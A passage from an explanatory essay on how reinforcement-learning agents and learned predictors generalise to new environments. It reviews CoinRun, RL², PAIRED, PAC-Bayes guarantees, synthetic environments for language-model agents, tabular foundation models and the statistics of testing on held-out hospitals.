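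The agent collects its own training data, so a robot that never tries the service lift learns nothing about where the lift goes. The agent's mistakes can also build up. A robot that takes a wrong turn at 1% of its decisions has a 37% chance of making 100 decisions without one, and after a wrong turn it may be in a corridor unlike any it trained in. The robot can often notice the mistake and turn back, though, which a diagnostic rule can't do. An agent that will work in new buildings needs to be good at recovering from mistakes, but training in a few familiar ones gives it little reason to learn how.

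### Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads every training map correctly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo, even though that was the worse policy in every training zoo. The new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos, so a shift in the distribution can't explain the failure.

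Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar problem with pictures of clothes. The agent sees a picture and has to say which of ten kinds of clothing it shows. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm. The resulting policy always gives the same answer to the same picture, so on a new picture the agent is either right immediately or makes the same mistake 20 times.

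Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% of being a coat and 10% of being a dress.

| Policy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess shirt | 8 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the probabilities | 1.9 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to their square roots | 1.7 |
| Guess shirt, then coat, then dress | 0.5 |

If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary classification, "shirt" would be the best answer, but when it can try again, always guessing "shirt" is the worst policy in the table. The best policy is a process of elimination, which requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. The square-root rule is the best policy without memory if the number of guesses is unlimited. The agent can't learn any of this in training, because it knows the label of every training picture and never needs a second guess.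 In the experiment, DQN did worse on new pictures than both an agent that used elimination and one that guessed at random after its first mistake, although all three did equally well in training.

Both problems are *fully observed*, meaning the current observation contains everything needed to choose the best action. The map shows where the otters are, and the picture determines the label. But after training on finitely many environments, the agent still doesn't know exactly how maps relate to enclosures or pictures to labels, because many possible relationships fit its training data. Ghosh and colleagues model this by imagining that every episode begins with a random draw from these possibilities, weighted by how probable they are given the data, and that the agent doesn't know which one was drawn. This hidden information makes the problem *partially observed*. They call it an *epistemic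 POMDP* (partially observed Markov decision process).

They prove that a policy's expected return in this imagined problem equals its expected return in the real test, provided the agent started with the right prior. The best policy for new environments is therefore the best policy for a partially observed problem. Such policies usually need memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about what is hidden. The condition on the prior is hard to meet, since the right prior depends on the distribution that nobody can write down.

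A policy that is best in nearly every possible environment can still be a bad choice. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that pressing a button earns 1 point and thinks there is a 1% chance that it loses 200. Pressing is the best action in 99% of the possible environments, but it loses about 1 point on average. The best action under uncertainty may not even be the best action in any of the possible environments. Suppose one of two buttons earns 1 point and the other loses 2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each press has an expected value of −0.5, so an agent without memory should press neither, although pressing the good button would be better in either environment. An agent with memory can press one, see what happens, and use the good button from then on, which earns 8.5 points on average over ten steps.

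### How many levels an agent needs

Experiments had already shown that agents specialise heavily in their training environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right, which matters when new levels break that pattern. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on a practically unlimited supply that came to about two million.

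Each agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with more levels spent less time on each one. Only the number of environments changed, while total experience stayed fixed. Domain generalisation lacks this kind of comparison. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network and by a deeper one called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
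|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the small network and IMPALA both solved almost every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. Training on more levels helped a lot, and so did using IMPALA, which did better on new levels after training on 500 levels than the small network did after training on 4,000.

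Cobbe and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation from 500 levels. Standard techniques from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights or covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles, helped, but making the agent act more randomly helped more than any of them. One explanation, from Ghosh and colleagues' argument, is that an agent that acts randomly is less likely to repeat a mistake forever. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding the same randomness everywhere can fail badly. The right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent should act decisively in a maze like those it knows and experiment more in an unfamiliar one.

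Harder games needed more levels. In one game, the agent had to find its way through mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells while seeing only the 9 by 9 cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 32,000 mazes, it solved 99% and 93%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000.

In another game, the agent collected coins scattered across platforms, and its training score first fell and then rose as the number of levels grew. The agent averaged 14.0 with 100 training levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 15.2 with about 410,000, while its score on new levels rose from 2.2 to 8.9 and then 15.2. In supervised learning, training performance usually declines as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as an implicit curriculum. An agent that can no longer memorise the levels has to learn skills that carry over between them,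 and these skills also help it on the training levels.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on Procgen, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games. In almost all of them, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

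The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much like the older Atari benchmark. Every episode started at the first level, and the agent moved on only when it succeeded. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but in millions of training steps they had sampled perhaps 20 environments. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

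These numbers reflect the algorithms of 2018 to 2020, mainly PPO, and are not a fixed requirement of reinforcement learning. Procgen became a common test for improvements. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition that its organisers believed was the first to focus on generalisation across a broad set of generated games.

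Ghosh and colleagues used Procgen to test LEEP, an algorithm based on their argument. LEEP draws four overlapping random subsets of the training levels and trains a policy on each. It penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy, which discourages the four from relying on details of their own levels. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the four disagree, which is a rough sign of uncertainty, the combined policy therefore spreads its probability over several actions.

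With 200 training levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in a fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new levels as it trained and ended up below the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO on the maze game, though by less, so part of the gain comes from combining several policies. The researchers chose four games known to have large gaps between training and test performance, so the results may not carry over to the other twelve games in the benchmark.

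### Learning to explore

LEEP relies on randomness, but the example with two buttons calls for memory. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) had already proposed training an agent to use its memory to learn about a new environment. The method resembles the training of the prediction networks in the section on priors, except that the network's own actions determine what evidence it gets. The network acts for several episodes in the same environment and keeps its memory from one episode to the next. At each step it receives the observation, its last action, the reward, and a signal if the episode has ended. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over *all* the episodes.

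The network learns to explore without an explicit instruction to do so, because exploring lowers reward in the first episode but raises it in every later one if it reveals where the goal is. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of research, describes the weights as the slow learner and the memory as the fast one.

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, it won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random choices and 82.8 for the Gittins index. The Gittins index is the best strategy for a version of the problem in which play never ends and later rewards count for less. The researchers also gave it the true distribution of payout chances, an advantage over RL², which learned from samples.

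RL² did less well on longer problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won an average of 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so it could represent a better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it.

They then trained an agent to find a target in small mazes using only camera images. They trained it on 1,000 combinations of maze and target position, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. When it succeeded, it took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode. The average fell to 39.1 in the second because the agent usually remembered where the target was. In a third episode, which training had not included, the average rose slightly to 42.6. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and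 the runs varied greatly.

### Billions of tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same idea on a far larger scale. Each environment is a simulated 3D world with objects, a goal and rules about how the objects combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The agent often can't see the rules, so it has to experiment. During training it gets one to six attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds.

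In a new task, the trained agent, AdA, tries different combinations of objects until it finds a solution, which it then carries out more efficiently. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its scores rose with practice about as fast as those of human players, or faster, though the human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA needed a memory that gave it access to stored records of earlier moments. A plain recurrent network, the kind used in RL², failed to adapt in these worlds.

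The team also measured the effect of the number of training tasks by comparing two pools of tasks. Each task combines a world with a game, which consists of a goal and a set of rules. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents of the same size scored higher on new tasks when they trained on the larger pool. The improvement was greatest on the tasks where scores were low, and greater for a large network than for a smaller one. The team takes this difference between networks as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

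The 200 million tasks are not independent draws, since each of the 4,000 worlds appears in 50,000 of them. An agent could therefore overfit to the worlds, which may explain why 200 million tasks were too few when CoinRun needed only thousands of levels. The larger pool of 25 billion tasks probably helped because it had a greater variety of worlds and games, though the experiment increased both together and so can't separate their effects. It can't have helped by letting the agent practise every task, because the main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps and an attempt takes at least 75, which is enough to practise at most about 5% of them.

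An automatic curriculum chose AdA's training tasks from the pool, selecting those at the edge of its ability because most random tasks were too hard or too easy to teach it much. This worked much better than uniform sampling, but guarantees for independently drawn training environments don't apply directly. The 1,000 test tasks still give a fair estimate of average performance. In one of the hand-designed tasks, which people could solve but AdA couldn't, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in the training distribution, despite the huge size of the pool.

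### Certifying a policy for new environments

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) provides a guarantee for a robot's policy before it is tried in a new environment, assuming only that environments are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Majumdar and colleagues considered treating the environment as a hidden part of the problem, as Ghosh and colleagues later did, but rejected this because it would require specifying a distribution over real environments. Their method does need a prior, but over policies, not environments, and the guarantee holds even if the prior is poor.

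The main step is to treat a whole environment as a single data point. The robot runs a policy in an environment from start to finish, and the result is one cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if it hits something and 0 if it doesn't. Its actions may affect its later observations in complicated ways, but all of this happens inside the run. The PAC-Bayes inequality for classifiers then applies, with environments in place of patients. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training environments,

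expected cost in a new environment ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

P₀ is the prior over policies, and P is the posterior, from which the robot draws its policy.

With n = 1,000 training environments, a divergence KL(P‖P₀) of 20 and δ = 0.01, ln(2√n/δ) is about 8.75, and the added term is √((20 + 8.75)/2,000) ≈ 0.12. If the robot collides in 5% of its training environments, the guarantee is an expected collision rate of at most 17% in new ones. With the same divergence and δ, the added term would be 0.37 for 100 environments and 0.04 for 10,000.

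The formula doesn't contain the length of a run or the complexity of the robot's sensors. Majumdar and colleagues train the robot by minimising the right-hand side, so a policy far from the prior must have a training cost low enough to offset that distance. This discourages memorisation. In the zoo example, a robot that had memorised every training map would probably be much further from its prior than one that looks through windows, so this kind of training might favour looking through windows.

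The table compares the guaranteed success rates, which hold with 99% confidence, with measured ones. (For the final guarantees, the researchers used a slightly tighter form of the inequality.)

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, 50 possible policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Simulated vehicle, 50 possible policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
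| Simulated vehicle, 50 possible policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated vehicle, continuous range of policies | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Simulated arm, grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Real drone, 100 possible policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

The vehicle had to cross a space with 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using distance readings in 20 directions. Training on 100 environments was enough to find a good policy among 50 simple ones. Increasing the number to 10,000 barely changed the vehicle's real performance but raised the guarantee by 8 points. With 100 environments, choosing from a continuous range of policies instead gave slightly higher measured success but a weaker guarantee.

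The arm used a neural network to decide where to grip objects it hadn't seen before. Most of the network had already been trained on photographs, and the researchers trained only its last three layers. The arm grasped 82.0% of the new objects when training included the penalty for moving away from the prior, and 78.0% when the researchers minimised the training loss alone. The penalty therefore seems to improve performance as well as provide a guarantee, though this is a single comparison.

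The drone had to avoid large cylinders in a netted area. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guarantee but also with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. All of its training environments were simulated, so the guarantee strictly covers new simulated environments. It extends to real flights only if the simulator matches the drone and its surroundings well enough. The guarantee is also for the average goal, so a policy with an 88.6% success rate could still crash every time in one environment out of nine.

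## Where the sampled environments come from

Every guarantee so far, including the one for Majumdar and colleagues' drone, covers only new environments produced by the same process as the training sample. A company therefore has to ask what that process was.

### A rule for who gets into the sample

The main objection to learning from sampled environments is that deciding how to collect the sample brings back part of the specification that sampling was supposed to avoid. A sample needs a rule that determines which environments can enter it and how often. If the company emails its existing customers and trains on the first ten hospitals that reply, then Q is a distribution over customers who answer emails quickly. The company chose that distribution, even though nobody wrote it down.

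A rule for sampling environments can be far less detailed than a distribution over them. Drawing hospitals at random from a national register takes one sentence to describe, yet it determines even frequencies that nobody has measured, such as how often old scanners and elderly patients occur together, because the hospitals are real. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for simulators. In its example, the developer of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin may not know how the objects typically lie, but can easily say that their positions vary. The developer then has to specify a domain of environments, but not a full distribution over it.

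The reply works well where a register exists and the hospitals on it cooperate. Suppose 60% of hospitals have modern records systems and 80% of those agree to take part, while only 20% of the others do. Modern hospitals then make up 86% of the participants, even though the lottery was fair. There is no register of kitchens, and people don't even agree on what counts as one task when listing the tasks a language model might be given.

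### Collected environments and their effective number

When researchers don't choose environments at random, they usually collect the ones that are easiest to get, which tend to resemble each other. Two hospitals may belong to the same chain, or two public datasets may be copies of one file with different column names. The learner can then find out less from these environments than from the same number of unrelated ones.

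Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose n hospitals come from chains that each contribute k of them, and a rule's errors at two hospitals in the same chain have correlation ρ. The average error over all n hospitals is then only as precise an estimate as an average over

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent hospitals. This is the *effective number* of environments. With 100 hospitals from ten chains and ρ = 0.5, it is about 18. Collecting another 100 hospitals from the same ten chains raises it only to 19, and it can never pass 20. If all the hospitals in a chain were identical, it would be 10.

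The formula concerns the precision of an average, so the company can't substitute 18 for n in the earlier guarantees. If the chains are independent draws, it can safely count each chain as one environment, but then n is 10 and the guarantee covers a new chain. DeepMind's 200 million tasks had the same problem on a larger scale because they shared 4,000 simulated worlds.

To keep their test tables out of a training collection of public datasets, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, checked whether two tables came from a common source. They compared the datasets' names, shapes and column names, computed fingerprints of individual rows and columns, and read the descriptions by hand. The same checks could show how many distinct tables a training collection contains, but they wouldn't reveal subtler links, such as tables from two hospitals that bought the same software.

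### Environments built by an adversary

A simulator can generate any number of environments, but something has to choose its settings. Domain randomisation draws them at random from ranges that a designer picks. In *unsupervised environment design*, the designer provides a simulator that has free parameters, and an algorithm sets them in response to the learner's progress. Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea with an algorithm called PAIRED.

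In the main test, an agent has to find a goal on a grid while seeing only the cells near it. The free parameters are the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles. Random placement scatters the obstacles and rarely produces a corridor. An adversary that earns reward whenever the agent fails can wall off the goal, so the agent learns nothing.

PAIRED trains three networks. The *protagonist* is the agent that the designer wants to use, the *antagonist* is a second agent, and the *adversary* builds the environments. Training repeats these steps:

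1. The adversary builds a maze by placing one object at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm calculates the *regret*, which is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase the regret, and the protagonist to reduce it.

Strictly, regret is measured against the best possible policy for that maze. Nobody knows that policy, so the antagonist stands in for it. The returns in this table are invented, with higher returns for reaching the goal in fewer steps.

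| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short corridor that only the antagonist can solve | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long labyrinth that only the antagonist can solve | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The adversary gets no reward for trivial or impossible mazes, and the most for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist can handle short corridors, the regret on them disappears and the adversary has to build something harder, which creates a curriculum that nobody had to plan.

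Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist couldn't do better by changing their strategies together, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They relate this result to proposals for making decisions without probabilities. Domain randomisation follows Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely. An adversary trained only to make the agent fail follows Abraham Wald's *maximin* rule, which picks the policy with the best worst case. PAIRED follows Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule.

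Minimax regret is an alternative to specifying a distribution over environments, and it still works when some environments can't be solved. If one maze has no solution, every policy has the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer a good policy to a bad one. But every policy has zero regret in that maze, so only the solvable mazes affect which policy minimax regret selects. Dennis and colleagues prove that when rewards clearly separate success from failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy. This guarantee holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, and training several networks against each other doesn't always converge.

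The researchers tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts from each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither. That is a large improvement, although the PAIRED agents still failed most of the time. The test mazes also used the same grid and kinds of object as the simulator. PAIRED can't add kinds of object that the designer hasn't provided, such as lifts or locked doors.

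### Why a curriculum isn't an independent sample

In PAIRED, each maze depends on how the agents performed in earlier ones, so the mazes are not independent draws and their distribution keeps changing. Difficult mazes also appear more often than they would under any plausible Q.

This means that performance in training doesn't reliably predict performance in use. Suppose a robot fails in 30% of buildings with a locked door and in 2% of other buildings. If 60% of the buildings in its curriculum have a locked door, it fails in 19% of the curriculum's buildings. If only 5% of real buildings have one, it would fail in 3.4% of real buildings. The training figure is too pessimistic here, but it could be too optimistic if the curriculum neglected a kind of building that is common in reality. Training on sampled tasks also makes an agent with memory treat their frequencies as its prior, so a robot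 with memory might start looking for keys in buildings that have no locked doors. A designer who knew how often each kind of building occurs could correct for the difference by weighting each kind, but that again requires knowing Q.

A curriculum can still be the better way to train, as it was for DeepMind's AdA. *EnvHarness* (2026) found the same with language-model agents that repair software. It compared environments tailored to an agent's current weaknesses with equal numbers of environments drawn without regard to the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, agents scored 52.13% with existing benchmark environments, 50.37% with generated ones, and higher than both with tailored ones. The agents learned by saving written skills, so the result may not carry over to training that changes a model's weights. A company could reasonably train on a curriculum and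 keep a separate random sample of environments for measuring the result.

### Environments for language-model agents

For a language-model agent, an environment is typically a piece of software with tools, a task and a program that checks the result. Developers now produce these in large numbers, mostly with other language models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on one of its open models, describes an automatic agent that created 1,827 environments. The agent builds a setting and a set of tools, then writes a task, a solution and code to verify the solution. It makes the task harder step by step, adding tools if the existing ones are no longer enough. For programming, DeepSeek took millions of reported faults from GitHub, each paired with the change that fixed it, and used them to build working copies of the software. DeepSeek's prompts came from the internet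 or from language models rather than from conversations with users.

DeepSeek's more recent pipeline, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), runs more checks and turns failures that employees report from real use into new environments. One agent sets up the software and removes any traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, and an inspector looks for factual errors, mismatches between the task and its scoring, and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes any problems the inspector finds and adjusts scoring that is too easy or too hard.

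These pipelines are good at producing environments that run, but they involve many choices about what can enter the sample. A GitHub bug is available only if somebody reported it publicly and somebody fixed it. DeepSeek's employees probably don't use a model the way an accountant would. Adjusting difficulty favours tasks near the limits of current models, as a curriculum does. The same agent also built all 1,827 environments. If it always creates tidy databases, a model could train on every environment without seeing two records that contradict each other. Sampling more environments from this agent would show more accurately what it produces, which may differ a lot from what users have on their computers.

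Other developers have built comparable collections. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes AWM and RLVE. AWM has over 1,000 environments, each with its own database, while RLVE has 400 and raises the difficulty when an agent's accuracy passes 90%. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately break a working system and the faults become repair tasks. Totals from such projects are hard to compare because they count different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) recommends distinguishing between more attempts, more tasks under the same rules, and more environments with different rules. *EnvFactory* (2026), for example, has 2,575 training tasks but only 85 environments.

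### More environments with the same training budget

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered 200 puzzles and games, such as Othello, small sudokus and mazes, and set 30 aside at random for testing. They trained models that take both images and text as input, varying which of the remaining environments the training samples came from but keeping the total at 7,680 per model. The table shows results on the 30 unseen environments for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Single-turn scores are success rates, and multi-turn scores are returns on a scale up to 100.

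| Training environments | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Training on thirty random environments, spread evenly over categories, worked about as well as training on all 170 for single-turn tasks and somewhat worse for multi-turn ones. Thirty carefully selected environments beat both. To select them, the researchers had GPT-5 break down recordings of agents' behaviour into abilities, such as locating a target. An algorithm then added environments one at a time, favouring those that required new abilities. It penalised environments that resembled earlier choices and those whose training updates changed the model in the opposite direction to the updates from earlier choices.

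Conflict between the 170 environments seems to matter more than repetition, which is a reason not to conclude that their effective number is about 30. The smaller model's scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8 without the penalty for conflict, and to 18.6 and 11.0 without the penalty for resemblance. The researchers also compared one model trained on a mixture of environments with separate models for each environment. Mixing lowered performance by 10.7% when the models had to read images, but by only 1.3% when they got the same information as text.

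How much an additional environment helps also depends on whether the learner has time to learn from it and on what it shares with the others. Training on all 170 environments left about 45 samples for each, compared with 256 for each when training on 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training. In CoinRun, by contrast, agents trained for 256 million steps, and more levels helped a lot. CoinRun's levels all belong to one game, so practice on one level usually helps on the next, whereas practising Othello may do little for sudoku.

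Other studies report steadier gains but separate the causes less well. *EnvFactory* trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and tool use improved each time. The paper infers diminishing returns because the gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of environment did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The number of environments and the source of the problems both changed, so either could explain the difference. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* concludes that gains from adding environments run out quickly unless the environments are also varied, which fits these results.

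### Tables as a test of written distributions

Prediction from tables allows a more direct comparison between writing down a distribution and sampling from the world. Each table is an environment, such as the patient records of one hospital, and its labelled rows are the adaptation data. TabPFN, presented by Noah Hollmann and colleagues in 2023, is a transformer that predicts the missing labels of the other rows by in-context learning. They trained it only on synthetic tables. A program generates a random network of causes and effects, samples rows from it, and picks one of the variables as the label. The trained model approximates Bayesian prediction with this program as its prior, so its designers wrote down a distribution over environments.

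*TabDPT* (2024) trains on real tables instead, hiding one column at a time and having the model predict it from the rest. One table therefore supplies many prediction problems, but they don't count as independent environments because they share an origin. With the same architecture and amount of compute, training on real tables gave a lower test loss throughout training than using data from TabPFN's generator. This result favors sampling real tables, but the comparison used an early generator.

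Several later models learned from synthetic tables first, then from real ones too. Garg and colleagues continued training the second version of TabPFN on real tables after it had been trained on over 100 million synthetic ones. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a later model and a variant fine-tuned on real tables, and *TabICLv2* (2026) compared the model with its variant on a large benchmark called TALENT. In *FTFM*, Grabocka (2026) trained a new model on synthetic tables alone, then on an equal mixture of synthetic and real ones.

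| Model | Measure | Synthetic only | With real tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, second version | Normalised AUC (higher is better) | 0.954 | 0.976 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | Average rank (lower is better) | 5.45 | 5.11 |
| FTFM | Mean error (lower is better) | 0.1692 | 0.1614 |

Real tables helped each time, but they weren't the only change. FTFM's synthetic stage used 1,024 labelled rows per table, while the later stages used up to 32,768 and added hundreds of thousands of training steps. Garg and colleagues found that their gain grew as they raised the number of rows from 2,048, as in the original synthetic training, to 20,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on larger tables, which a program could also have generated.

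The choice of real tables mattered more than their number. Garg and colleagues got their best result from 71 tables that they picked by hand from two public collections. When they instead used about 97,000 tables from web pages, the model became worse than it had been before. The researchers attribute this mainly to the tables' small size, which averaged about 100 rows and seven columns. A third collection, of 658 medium-sized tables, helped a little.

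### Better generators

A better generator can also compensate for a lack of real tables. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) kept the architecture and the number of synthetic tables (40,000) fixed and changed only the program that generated the tables. Richer causal structures improved predictions, and so did realistic flaws such as missing values, wrong labels and extreme outliers. Combining the most varied structures with the strongest flaws worked less well than expected, possibly because 40,000 tables were too few to learn from so much variety.

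TabICLv2, which was trained only on synthetic tables, had an average rank of 4.66 on the TALENT benchmark, ahead of the fine-tuned TabPFN-2.5 at 5.11. On another benchmark, TabArena, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports Elo ratings of 1574 for TabICLv2, 1542 for the fine-tuned TabPFN-2.5, and 1448 for TabDPT even after tuning. The uncertainty is roughly 50 to 100 points in each direction, so the first two are indistinguishable. The models also differ in architecture, so their ranks don't isolate the effect of the training tables.

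*From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) reconstructed the generators that produced four models' training tables and checked how closely their output resembled the tables in TabArena and TALENT. Models whose generators covered the real tables better generally predicted better. The researchers caution that only a comparison with the same architecture and training could show that coverage was the cause.

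A model can do worse on kinds of tables that were missing from its training. On BeyondArena, a benchmark of 98 classification tables, FTFM ranked first of 29 methods overall, but 15th on tables with columns that take very many different values and 17th where it had to predict later rows from earlier ones. Grabocka attributes these lower ranks to the lack of such tables in training. Size may partly explain the 17th place, because the tables ordered in time also tend to be large (*TabPFN-3.5*, 2026).

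That report, from Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, shows how designers respond to such gaps. Earlier models had done badly on BeyondArena's wide tables, on columns with many distinct values, and on *grouped* tables, where the test rows come from a group, such as a new hospital, that is missing from the labelled rows. Prior Labs adjusted its generator to produce more such tables and also changed the architecture. By its own account, the TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first on seven benchmarks, although tuned conventional networks still lead on BeyondArena's grouped, time-ordered and very large tables.

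So the written distribution depends partly on real environments. Its designers saw where their models failed on real tables and rewrote the program accordingly. They used the real tables as evidence about Q, as a meta-learner does, but made the updates by hand. This makes TabPFN a weaker example of a distribution that somebody simply wrote down. It also suggests that a company with few hospitals could use them to find out what its simulator lacks.

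When real environments are scarce, training on both real and synthetic ones seems to work best. Few public databases contain *relational* data, which consist of several linked tables, such as patients, visits and prescriptions. *Path to Prior-Data Fitted Relational Models via Learned Latent Multi-table Representations* (2026) found that a model trained only on synthetic databases beat models trained only on real ones on unfamiliar kinds of database. It attributes this to the narrow range of real databases, which ties a model to their particular layouts. Training on real databases and then on synthetic ones gave the best results. *PluRel* (2026) trained on synthetic databases first and then on real ones, and also did better than with real data alone, apart from slight losses on some tasks.

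Tables are a favourable case for hand-written distributions because every new table comes with labelled rows. If the generator gives the right kind of table even a small probability, a few thousand rows can outweigh the error in its prior. A hospital that has to use a diagnostic rule unchanged can't correct it with its own data, so TabPFN's success is only weak evidence that a company could train such a rule on hospitals drawn from a hand-written distribution.

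## What tests on held-out environments can establish

The company can test its diagnostic tool at hospitals that it kept out of training. This test requires no assumptions about the training method, the hypothesis class, or where the training hospitals came from. If these *held-out environments* are independent draws from Q, the tool's errors there are a fair sample of its errors at future customers. But each hospital adds only one entry to that sample, so the sample can be small even when the test includes a huge number of patients.

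### Ten thousand patients

Suppose a rule's error averages 0.20 over all hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between hospitals, and the company tests the rule on 10,000 patients in total. If it treats them as independent trials, it will calculate a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/10,000) = 0.004. That is correct only if every patient comes from a different hospital. With n hospitals and m patients in each, the variance of the estimated average error is

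σ²/n + w/(nm).

Here σ² = 0.08² = 0.0064 is the variance of the true error between hospitals, and w = 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.0064 = 0.1536 is the variance of a single patient's result within a hospital, averaged over hospitals.

| Hospitals | Patients in each | First term | Second term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.00064 | 0.000015 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.000064 | 0.000015 | 0.009 |
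| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0000064 | 0.000015 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0000006 | 0.000015 | 0.004 |

With ten hospitals, differences between hospitals cause 98% of the estimate's variance. Testing a million patients at the same ten would lower the standard error only from 0.0256 to 0.0253. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.26 with ten hospitals, and from 0.18 to 0.22 with a hundred.

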